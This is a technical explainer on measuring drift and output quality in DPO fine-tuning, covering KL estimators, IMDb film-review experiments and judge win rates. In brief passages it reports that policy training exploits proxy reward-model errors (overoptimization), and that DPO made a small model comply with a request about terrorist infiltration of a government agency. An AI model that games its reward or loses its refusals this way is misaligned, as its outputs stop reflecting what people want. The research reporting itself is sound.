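# Measuring drift and output quality in direct preference optimization

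## What a DPO training run records and what it leaves out

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains one model to score answers and another to earn high scores. DPO uses no scoring model and generates no answers during training. It trains on a fixed file of existing answers, so a run is simple and takes little compute. Every number in the log of a DPO run therefore describes the answers in that file, not the ones the trained model would write itself.

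### From comparisons to a loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. DPO uses the policy being trained and a frozen reference model, which marks the starting point. The reference model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate good answers. The data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a response that a labeller chose and one that the labeller rejected. In the textbook version the reference model wrote both responses, but developers often reuse public datasets with responses from another model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

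Getting from comparisons to a training signal takes an assumption about how people choose. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

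Two responses with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

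$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence in the second term is a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and beta is the price of each unit of movement. This problem has an exact solution on paper: multiply the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. DPO runs the solution backwards. Solving for the reward gives

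$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, a sum over all possible responses that nobody can compute for a real model. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is the DPO loss, with $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

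$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

The implicit reward of a response is beta times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if less probable. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the margin into a predicted probability that the labeller chose as they did. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is higher when the probability is lower. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.693.

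Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight that starts at one half and shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. Other responses are not in the formula, but their probabilities still change because all responses share the same network parameters and their probabilities must sum to one.

In RLHF, beta multiplies an estimate of drift that the algorithm computes during training, whereas in DPO it sets how large a log-ratio difference a given margin requires. A margin of 1 requires a difference of 2 if beta is 0.5, and of 10 if beta is 0.1. Smaller values of beta therefore usually allow more drift, though no term in the loss measures it.

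### The numbers in the log

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, lists what the software logs. Apart from bookkeeping such as the learning rate, it lists the loss, the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the average margin between those rewards, the responses' average log-probabilities and raw scores, two statistics on next-token predictions, and the implicit-reward accuracy. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs with a positive margin. It differs from ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability. The list does not include KL divergence to the reference model or any freshly generated text.

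*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) points out that the loss depends on beta, so its values are not directly comparable between runs with different beta settings. For example, a pair with a log-ratio difference of 2 has a loss of 0.598 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.313 at a beta of 0.5, even though the policy is the same. Changing beta does not affect a given policy's accuracy, because multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign. Logging conventions also differ between tools. A sample log in a DPO guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, taken about 8% of the way through a run, shows a loss of 0.684, an average chosen reward of 0.054 and an average rejected reward of 0.032. The logged margin is 0.0021, about a tenth of the difference between those two rewards.

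### Two directions of KL divergence

Drift is missing from the log because of where the data come from. KL divergence compares two probability distributions, and its value depends on which one comes first. With the policy first it is the reverse KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The forward KL swaps the two models, averaging $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)$ over responses from the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Both the forward and reverse KL are zero if the models agree and positive otherwise. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the reverse KL penalizes a policy for giving high probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model, while the forward KL penalizes it for giving low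 probability to responses that are likely under the reference model.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) stresses that estimating reverse KL requires responses from the current policy, whereas stored responses from the reference model are enough for forward KL. A DPO run produces no responses from the policy, so someone has to generate them afterwards to estimate reverse KL.

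*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines reverse KL and implicit reward using the same log-ratio. The average implicit reward over the policy's own responses is therefore beta times the reverse KL. The trainer logs an average implicit reward over stored responses instead, so dividing the logged value by beta does not give the reverse KL.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses the stored responses to approximate the forward KL. Developers have usually fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, so those responses should resemble what the reference model would write. If they do, the average log-ratio on chosen responses is roughly the negative of the forward KL, and a falling chosen reward is a sign of drift. Song and colleagues dispute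 the premise. They find it more realistic to assume that the reference model resembles the source of all the responses, including the rejected ones, and add that it may also give some weight to responses the dataset never sampled. The approximation is still useful as a rough estimate because it needs no extra computation.

### Proxy and gold

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning must generate responses at every training step, because its objective is an average over the policy's own responses. This makes it easy to compare the probabilities of those responses under the policy and the reference model. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the TRL page for the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, lists the KL divergence to the reference model and the average reward-model score among the logged metrics. The software also prints sample completions at intervals for developers to read.

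A rising reward-model score is weak evidence of better answers. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and training exploits its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and called its scores gold. This gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a decline known as overoptimization.

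*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold score grew slowly with more data, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

DPO has no direct counterpart of the proxy curve. Gao and colleagues could plot one because their proxy was a separate model that stayed fixed while the policy changed, and because they used it to score fresh responses. DPO's implicit reward is computed from the policy, so it changes with every update. By the identity above, plotting its scores for the policy's own responses against reverse KL gives a straight line with slope beta, however good or bad the responses are. The gold curve can still be plotted for DPO, because it needs only responses from the finished policy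 and a grader. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used verdicts from the language model GPT-4 in place of gold scores.

### An example with three responses

The same paper illustrates the blind spot with a small example. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset holds two comparisons, in which one labeller preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. Neither comparison includes C. The paper gives no reference probabilities for this example, but if we assume 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, we can work out the drift by hand.

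Since A and B have the same reference probability, the margin for "A over B" is beta times $\log(\pi(A)/\pi(B))$, and the margin for "B over A" is its negative. Making A more probable than B lowers the loss on the first comparison and raises it by more on the second. With a margin of 1, the losses are 0.313 and 1.313, an average of 0.813. The average loss is lowest when A and B are equally probable, with a loss of $\log 2$ on each comparison. The loss does not depend on the probability of C, so all policies that make A and B equally probable have the same loss, whether they never produce C or almost always do.

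| Probabilities of A, B, C | Loss per pair | Average log-ratio of chosen responses | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (reference) | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.22 | 0.22 | infinite |
| 0.005, 0.005, 0.99 | 0.693 | −4.38 | 1.54 | 3.19 |
| approaching 0, 0, 1 | 0.693 | falls without limit | approaches 1.61 | grows without limit |

The last row is a limit because at exactly (0, 0, 1) both log-ratios are minus infinity, so their difference is undefined. The reverse KL stays finite and tends to $\log(1/0.2)$, or 1.61 nats, about seven times its value for the even split between A and B.

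The two comparisons don't constrain output quality either. Suppose A and B each score 5 out of 10. A policy that splits evenly between them averages 5. A policy that nearly always answers C averages about 9 if C is excellent and about 1 if C is terrible, and the comparisons give no information about how good C is.

The shortcut for forward KL also fails in this example. For the even split, the average log-ratio on chosen responses is positive, which would imply an impossible forward KL of −0.22. The true value is infinite, because the policy never gives C, which the reference model gives one time in five. The dataset leaves out C, so its chosen responses do not resemble the reference model's output, which is the objection Song and colleagues raise.

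Solutions with equal loss are not necessarily equally likely to result from training. In this example, the reference model already minimizes the loss and the gradients from the two comparisons cancel, so on average training does not push the model toward C. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues therefore also trained a small neural network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. Under DPO and two related losses, the probability of both sequences in the pair fell, and a substantial share of the probability went to sequences outside the data.

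DPO leaves larger models the same freedom, over a far bigger space of responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states generally that if the data collection process never produces a response, the policy's probability for that response does not affect the DPO loss and can be arbitrary. Song and colleagues prove that the reverse KL of a DPO policy can be infinite even if its implicit reward is accurate on average over the reference model's responses. Their construction moves a little probability from responses the reference model covers to one that has zero probability under the reference model. Ordinary language models give every response some probability, so in practice the reverse KL can be large but not infinite. On Reddit post summarization, they measured a reverse KL of 44.9 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model after DPO. Adding a penalty computed from the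 policy's own samples reduced it to 27.1.

The log shows part of this. If A and B both lose probability, the chosen and rejected rewards fall together, and the log records both. With only three responses, the lost probability must have gone to the third, but with a real model it could have gone to any other string of text, including a bad one. Chen and colleagues mention that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They also cite a case from Razin and colleagues (2025) in which a small Gemma model refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO training.

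Measuring drift would not show whether the answers had improved. Suppose C is two responses, one good and one bad, each with a reference probability of 0.1, and the trained model gives one of them 0.99 and A and B 0.005 each. The loss, the margins, the implicit rewards of A and B, and the reverse KL (2.23 nats) are the same whichever response gets the 0.99, so researchers would have to read or grade the response to tell the difference. The 2023 DPO paper ends with a similar open question, whether a slight drop in graded answer quality late in training was overoptimization. To find out, researchers have to sample from the trained model and measure separately how far it has moved from the reference model and whether its answers have improved.

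## Film-review models: estimating KL divergence after training

If the task is to continue a film review in a positive tone, a sentiment classifier can score every continuation, and researchers can define that score as the true reward. They then only have to estimate drift. Researchers have used this small task to compare DPO with other methods, and later to test the accuracy of drift estimates.

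### Reward plotted against drift

In the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI language model, on IMDb film reviews to get the reference model. Each prompt was the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review. The reference model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and a public sentiment classifier scored them. The four continuations formed six pairs per prompt, or 150,000 preference pairs in total. In each pair, the chosen response was the one with the higher probability of being positive. DPO trained only on these orderings, not on the scores.

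The comparison used 22 training runs across several algorithms. The DPO runs used beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and the PPO runs had KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12. After every 100 training steps, the team sampled from the current policy on test prompts and computed the average reward, which was the classifier's score, and the average reverse KL. Each checkpoint is a point on a graph of reward against KL. The upper edge of the points, called the frontier, shows the best reward that a method reached at a given KL. The comparison includes KL because a slightly higher reward may not be worth a much larger KL.

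DPO had the highest reward at every KL value. PPO did worse with a reward model learned from the pairs, and even with the classifier's own scores. In theory, DPO and PPO maximize the same objective, so the gap reflects how well each algorithm optimized it. The result is therefore evidence about particular PPO implementations on a small model, and other implementations might have done better. The task is also unusually clean. The classifier's labels contain no human disagreement, and they reflect only sentiment, so a dull or repetitive review can still score well.

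### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can list every text that the policy could write, so researchers estimate the reverse KL from a sample. The simplest method is plain Monte Carlo. Draw $M$ responses from the policy, compute the probability of each under both models, and average the log-ratios:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{\pi(y^{(m)}|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{(m)}|x)}.$$

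This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true KL, but individual log-ratios vary widely. Some are negative because the reference model assigns the response a higher probability than the policy does. With few samples, the whole estimate can be negative, although the true KL never is.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, worked through two alternatives, and his names for the estimators have stuck. Write $u$ for the inverted ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)/\pi(y|x)$. The plain estimator averages $k_1 = -\log u$. The second, $k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2$, is never negative and scatters less, but it is biased. The third starts from the fact that the average of $u$ over the policy's own samples is exactly one:

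$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u] = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) = 1.$$

(The last step requires the policy to give some probability to everything the reference model can write.) So $u-1$ averages zero, and adding any multiple of it to $k_1$ leaves the expected value alone. Statisticians call such an added term a control variate. It helps when it is high on the samples where the original estimate is low, and $u-1$ has this property, since $u$ is large exactly where $-\log u$ is very negative. Schulman set the multiple to one, which gives

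$$k_3 = (u - 1) - \log u.$$

Because $\log u$ is never greater than $u-1$, every single value of $k_3$ is zero or positive.

He tested the estimators on two normal distributions. When their means are 0.1 standard deviations apart, the true KL is 0.005, and the standard deviation of a single value is 20 times the true KL for $k_1$ but only 1.42 times for $k_3$. When the means are one standard deviation apart, the true KL is 0.5 and the ratios are 2 and 1.7, so most of the advantage of $k_3$ is gone. The bias of $k_2$ grows from 0.2% to 25% between these two cases. At two standard deviations apart, the true KL is 2 nats, and the same formulas give a standard deviation of 2.0 nats for $k_1$ and 7.0 for $k_3$, which makes $k_3$ the noisier estimator.

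### Why k3 breaks down

The variance of $k_3$ has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{Var}(k_3) = \mathrm{Var}(k_1) + \mathrm{Var}(u) - 2\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)\big].$$

The bracket is the variance that the control variate removes, and $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ is the variance it adds. $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ equals $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^2/\pi(y|x) - 1$, so it becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to a response that has high probability under the reference model. For example, consider a prompt with three possible responses, reference probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and two policies, one nearer to the reference with (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and one farther from it with (0.79, 0.20, 0.01).

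| Response | Reference | Nearer policy | Log-ratio | k3 | Farther policy | Log-ratio | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.41 | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | 2.39 | 0.01 | −3.91 | 45.09 |
| Mean over policy samples | | | 0.63 | 0.63 | | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Variance of one sample | | | 0.99 | 0.37 | | 0.75 | 19.7 |

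Both estimators have the right mean for both policies, but $k_3$ cuts the variance by more than half for the nearer policy and multiplies it by 26 for the farther one. The farther policy generates C once in a hundred samples on average, and that one sample contributes 45 to the total, nearly half of the estimate. In a batch of 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that C never appears, and the average of $k_3$ is then about 0.52 instead of 0.97. An unbiased estimator can therefore still come out too low in a large share of real experiments.

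The multiple of $u-1$ that minimizes the variance is the bracket in the formula divided by $\mathrm{Var}(u)$. It is 0.65 for the nearer policy and 0.11 for the farther one, and it reduces the variances to 0.13 and 0.43. But calculating it requires both KL divergences, which are unknown for a language model, so researchers have to fit the multiple from a sample. If the sample misses the rare responses, the fitted multiple will be wrong too.

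### Summing exact next-token divergences

A language model does not produce a response in one step, and a third estimator exploits this. Because token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio of a response is a sum with one term per token:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Plain Monte Carlo uses only the token that the policy happened to draw at each position. Yet both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at that position, so the average over all possible next tokens is available exactly. It is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Replacing each sampled term with this average gives

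$$\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi(v|x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi(v|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v|x,y_{<t})},$$

with $v$ running over the vocabulary. Statisticians call the replacement of a random quantity with its conditional average Rao-Blackwellization. The result is still unbiased, because averaging the conditional averages over all sampled prefixes gives back the overall average. It is never negative either, since it is a sum of KL divergences. In the example with three responses, if each response were a single token, this estimator would give 0.63 or 0.97 every time, with no variance at all. For longer texts some variance remains, because the prefixes are still random.

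Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) proposed this estimator for language models in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, after finding that none of the open-source RLHF libraries included it. It adds little computing time, because sampling already requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary. However, the software must keep those probabilities for both models, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs only one number from each model for each sampled token.

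### Measurements on a DPO-trained GPT-2

To test the estimators, Amini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with DPO on 5,000 IMDb examples, with four continuations and six pairs per example. They then sampled 4,000 continuations of each of 512 test prompts from the trained model. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, repeated the experiment with their own policy, trained at a beta of 0.1. The table gives the results in nats, with one sample per prompt.

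| Estimator | Mean, 2025 | Standard deviation, 2025 | Mean, 2026 repeat | Standard deviation, 2026 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 | 0.16 | 6.69 | 3.32 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 6.47 | 35.67 |
| k3 with a fitted multiple | 6.76 | 0.16 | 6.36 | 11.44 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 6.69 | 2.05 |

The two experiments agree on the ranking and on the size of the drift. In both, Rao-Blackwellization has the lowest standard deviation, $k_3$ does far worse than the plain average it was meant to improve on, and fitting the multiple never beats that average. Amini and colleagues also tried the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each distinct response by its chance of being in the sample. It matched plain Monte Carlo exactly, at 6.76 and 0.16. This is expected for long texts, because almost every sampled response is unique and the weights become nearly equal.

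The standard deviations in the repeat are about twenty times larger, probably because they describe a different quantity. Dividing the repeat's values of 3.32, 2.05 and 35.67 by the square root of 512 gives 0.15, 0.09 and 1.6, roughly the figures from 2025. The 2025 figures therefore seem to describe an average over all 512 prompts with one sample each, and the 2026 figures a single sample on a typical prompt. The larger figures are the ones to use for planning an experiment. For a standard error of 0.1 nats on a fixed set of prompts, plain Monte Carlo needs about 1,100 responses in total, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator about 420, and $k_3$ about 127,000.

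A standard deviation of 3 or 4 nats in the log-ratios is typical for this much drift. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, their variance must be twice their mean for $u$ to average one, so a KL of 6.69 implies a standard deviation of 3.7.

The mean of $k_3$ is too low in both experiments, although the estimator is unbiased in theory. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing $u$, but the missing-sample effect from the three-response example may also contribute. They traced the high variance to negative reviews, which the reference model often wrote and the trained policy almost never does. These reviews correspond to response C, and $u$ is enormous when one is sampled. The problem was worst on neutral prompts and on negative prompts chosen to work against the training.

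A response with a log-ratio of 6.76 nats is $e^{6.76}$, or about 860, times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. A policy that kept only a random 1 in 860 of the reference model's continuations (by probability) would have a KL of 6.76 nats. Making the continuations positive does not in itself require a KL this large. If half of the reference model's continuations were already positive, discarding the other half would give a KL of only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. DPO's pairs also rank one positive review above another, so training keeps changing the policy after the tone has become positive, and other features of the text can change too.

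### A correction to the variance guarantee

Amini and colleagues also offered a proof that their estimator never has a higher variance than plain Monte Carlo, but Re and colleagues found a counterexample with two-token responses. The policy generates "ax" and "bx" with probability 1/2 each. The reference model generates "ax" and "bx" with probability 1/4 each, and "bz" with probability 1/2. Every response from the policy is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model, so the log-ratio is always $\log 2$ and plain Monte Carlo has zero variance.

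The Rao-Blackwellized estimate varies with the first token. The policy splits evenly between "a" and "b" for that token, while the reference model gives them 1/4 and 3/4, so the divergence there is 0.14 nats. The models agree on the second token after "a", but after "b" their divergence is $\log 3$, or 1.10 nats. The estimate is therefore 0.14 if the first token is "a" and 1.24 if it is "b". Its mean is still 0.69, but its variance is 0.30. In the plain estimator, the low log-ratio for "b" offsets the high one that follows it, but the Rao-Blackwellized estimator loses this offset because it averages each position separately.

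This appears to be uncommon in real models. Re and colleagues compared the two estimators on eight combinations of policy, reference model and maximum length, with 512 prompts each. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator had the lower overall variance in all eight, and plain Monte Carlo had the lower variance on only 1.5% of prompts. That share was 12.3% for Tülu-3, an 8-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO. Combining the two estimators with a fitted weight removes most of the risk. In the GPT-2 experiment, it also reduced the standard deviation further, from 2.05 to 1.90.

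The gain varies a lot. In the GPT-2 repeat, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator had about 40% of the variance of plain Monte Carlo. The figure was 86% when Re and colleagues let the same model generate up to 256 tokens, and 77% for Tülu-3. The variance fell most for pairs of models that were close together. Between successive rounds of training on a Gemma-2 chat model, it was 6% to 11% of the plain figure, equivalent to using 9 to 17 times as many samples. For a finished DPO model that has moved far from its starting model, plain Monte Carlo with somewhat more samples is a reasonable choice.

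### Near the start of training, and inside it

Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, shows that rounding error can be larger than the KL when the two models almost agree, as they do at the first checkpoints of a run. The usual code rounds two log-probabilities before subtracting one from the other, which can erase a small difference. Exact sums over the vocabulary have a further weakness because their positive and negative terms are much larger than the total and have to cancel. Amos applies the correction from $k_3$ to every token in the vocabulary, which leaves the total unchanged and makes every term non-negative. This sum involves no sampling, so the variance problem does not arise.

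Amos's examples use 32-bit numbers, and lower precision makes the errors worse. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, log-probabilities between −2 and −4 come in steps of about 0.016. Between −64 and −128, where the total for a whole response can easily lie, the steps are 0.5. Adding up log-probabilities in bfloat16 can therefore introduce a rounding error of half a nat. That error is small relative to a drift of 6.76 nats, but it may be as large as the entire drift measured at the first checkpoint.

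The poor results for $k_3$ above come from using the ratio for a whole response. Training libraries usually compute $k_3$ for each token and add up the values, which is also unbiased for the KL of the sequence. Ratios for single tokens are far less extreme than their product, so this version should be steadier, though a token with near-zero probability under the policy can still cause a spike. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Comedy of Estimators* that $k_1$ and $k_3$ are both unbiased estimators of KL but can give biased gradients in reinforcement learning, depending on whether the code puts them in the reward or in the loss.

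### Why the stored responses cannot replace samples

It is tempting to skip the sampling and average the log-ratios over the preference dataset, since the training code has already computed them. Call the distribution of the stored responses $D$. Their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi).$$

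This is how much training has improved the model's fit to the stored responses, and it can be positive or negative. It equals the reverse KL if $D$ is the policy, and minus the forward KL if $D$ is the reference model. The shortcut with chosen responses is based on the second case.

The nearer policy from the three-response example shows how much the results can differ. The two models are the same in every row below, and only the source of the responses changes.

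| Source of the responses | Shares of A, B, C | Average log-ratio | Average k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The reference model | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −0.68 | 1.33 |
| A dataset with equal shares | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.25 | 1.01 |

A negative average log-ratio is at least a sign that something is wrong. $k_3$ is never negative, so it gives no such sign. Its value for the dataset is 1.01, which is believable but 59% too high. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* cautions that on tokens from any other source, the result is still a non-negative divergence but estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL.

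Summing exact next-token divergences along stored responses gives the correct average over next tokens at each prefix, but the prefixes still come from the dataset rather than the policy. If the policy has learned a new way to open a review, no stored prefix contains that opening, so the sum omits any divergence that follows it.

In principle, reweighting can correct the mismatch. If the reference model generated the stored responses, weighting each one by $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ makes the average an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL. In practice, this fails after several nats of drift because the responses that contribute most to the KL have weights in the hundreds or thousands, and the reference model almost never generates them. If the responses came from an unknown model, the weights can't be computed.

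### What has to match before two KL values are comparable

A KL value for a language model means little without knowing how it was measured. Song and colleagues report 44.9 nats for a summarization model, almost seven times the figure for the film-review model, but the two measurements differ in task, prompts, text length and training. Several measurement choices can change the value by a large factor even when the model stays the same.

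The KL figure depends on whether it covers a whole response or a single token. Spread over 50 tokens, 6.76 nats is 0.135 nats per token. The same rate over 256 tokens would come to 35 nats. There are also two ways to calculate a per-token average. If a 10-token response has a log-ratio of 5 and a 100-token response has a log-ratio of 10, the average per response is 7.5. Dividing each log-ratio by its response's length and then averaging gives 0.30 per token, while dividing the combined total by all 110 tokens gives 0.14. The units can also differ, and software that uses base-2 logarithms would report 6.76 nats as 9.75 bits.

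Next-token divergences are never negative, so letting a policy write more can raise the sequence KL but cannot lower it. A 50-token cap therefore leaves out any later drift. DPO models also tend to write longer responses than their reference models, which raises the sequence KL even if the divergence at each token stays the same.

Sampling temperature is easier to get wrong. Temperatures below 1 make a model sample its most probable tokens more often. In the three-response example, a temperature of 0.5 changes the nearer policy's sampling probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). Averaging the ordinary log-ratios over these samples gives 1.08 nats. Using the sharpened probabilities for the policy in the log-ratios gives 1.21, and using them for both models gives 1.80. The KL at temperature 1 is 0.63. The values 1.21, 1.80 and 0.63 are each a KL between two of these distributions,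 but 1.08 is not a KL between any of them. The temperature should also match the one used for grading. Researchers often grade answers sampled at a low temperature because those answers are better. In the 2023 paper, for example, DPO's summaries did best at temperature 0. A KL measured at temperature 1 then describes a more varied set of answers than the grader saw.

Filters that cut off improbable tokens similarly distort the estimates. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. If the three responses are single tokens, a share of 0.95 prevents the farther policy from writing C. Averaging over the remaining two gives 1.01 nats for the plain estimator and 0.52 for $k_3$, against a true value of 0.97. The plain estimate is about 5% too high, and $k_3$ is about 46% too low because C contributed nearly half of its total. Re and colleagues avoided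 both problems by sampling at temperature 1 with no filters, in 32-bit precision.

The reported KL is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are used. A model that has learned to be positive may need to change little after a glowing opening but a great deal after a hostile one, so a test set with more hostile openings can give a higher KL for the same model. Taking more samples per prompt reduces the noise in the average for those prompts but does not show what the KL would be for others.

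These choices vary across later versions of the film-review experiment. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) capped continuations at 60 new tokens, averaged over 10 generations, and swept beta from 0.025 to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) swept beta from 0.1 to 5 and sampled from each model twice, with different random seeds. Rafailov and colleagues had defined their sequence-level KL in a footnote as the sum of the divergences at each step. Read literally, this is the Rao-Blackwellized estimator that Amini and colleagues proposed under that name two years later.

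Noise also affects a frontier differently from an average, because a frontier keeps only the points with the most reward for the least KL. A checkpoint whose KL is underestimated by chance is therefore more likely to be on it. The frontier looks better as the estimates get noisier and as the sweep includes more checkpoints, so a comparison of two methods is fair only if they have similar numbers of checkpoints and samples.

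DPO ranked first in the 2023 plot, but *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reported two variants of DPO that reached higher rewards than the original at low divergence. The paper used the same size of GPT-2 and the same classifier, and plotted reward against the average "sequential KL", a sum of next-token divergences along a response. The comparison is informative because it uses one measure of drift for all the methods, although the two variants also control that measure during training. It does not show where the variants would fall on the 2023 graph, because nobody has measured them under the 2023 conditions.

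## Judge models as a substitute for human preference

In the film-review experiments, a classifier's score was the true reward by definition. No such score exists for chatbot answers or summaries of forum posts, whose quality depends on what people prefer. Collecting human comparisons for every checkpoint is slow and expensive, so DPO studies often use a strong language model as the judge instead. The result is a judge win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge chooses the policy's response over a baseline response.

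### From responses to a win rate

Researchers take prompts that the policy did not see in training and sample one response to each. They pair it with a baseline response to the same prompt, written by a person or another model. A judging instruction shows the judge the prompt and both responses, labelled A and B, and asks which is better. For the summaries in the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a one-sentence comparison and then a single letter. A win scores 1, a loss 0 and a tie ½, and the win rate is the average score over $N$ prompts:

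$$\hat w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i.$$

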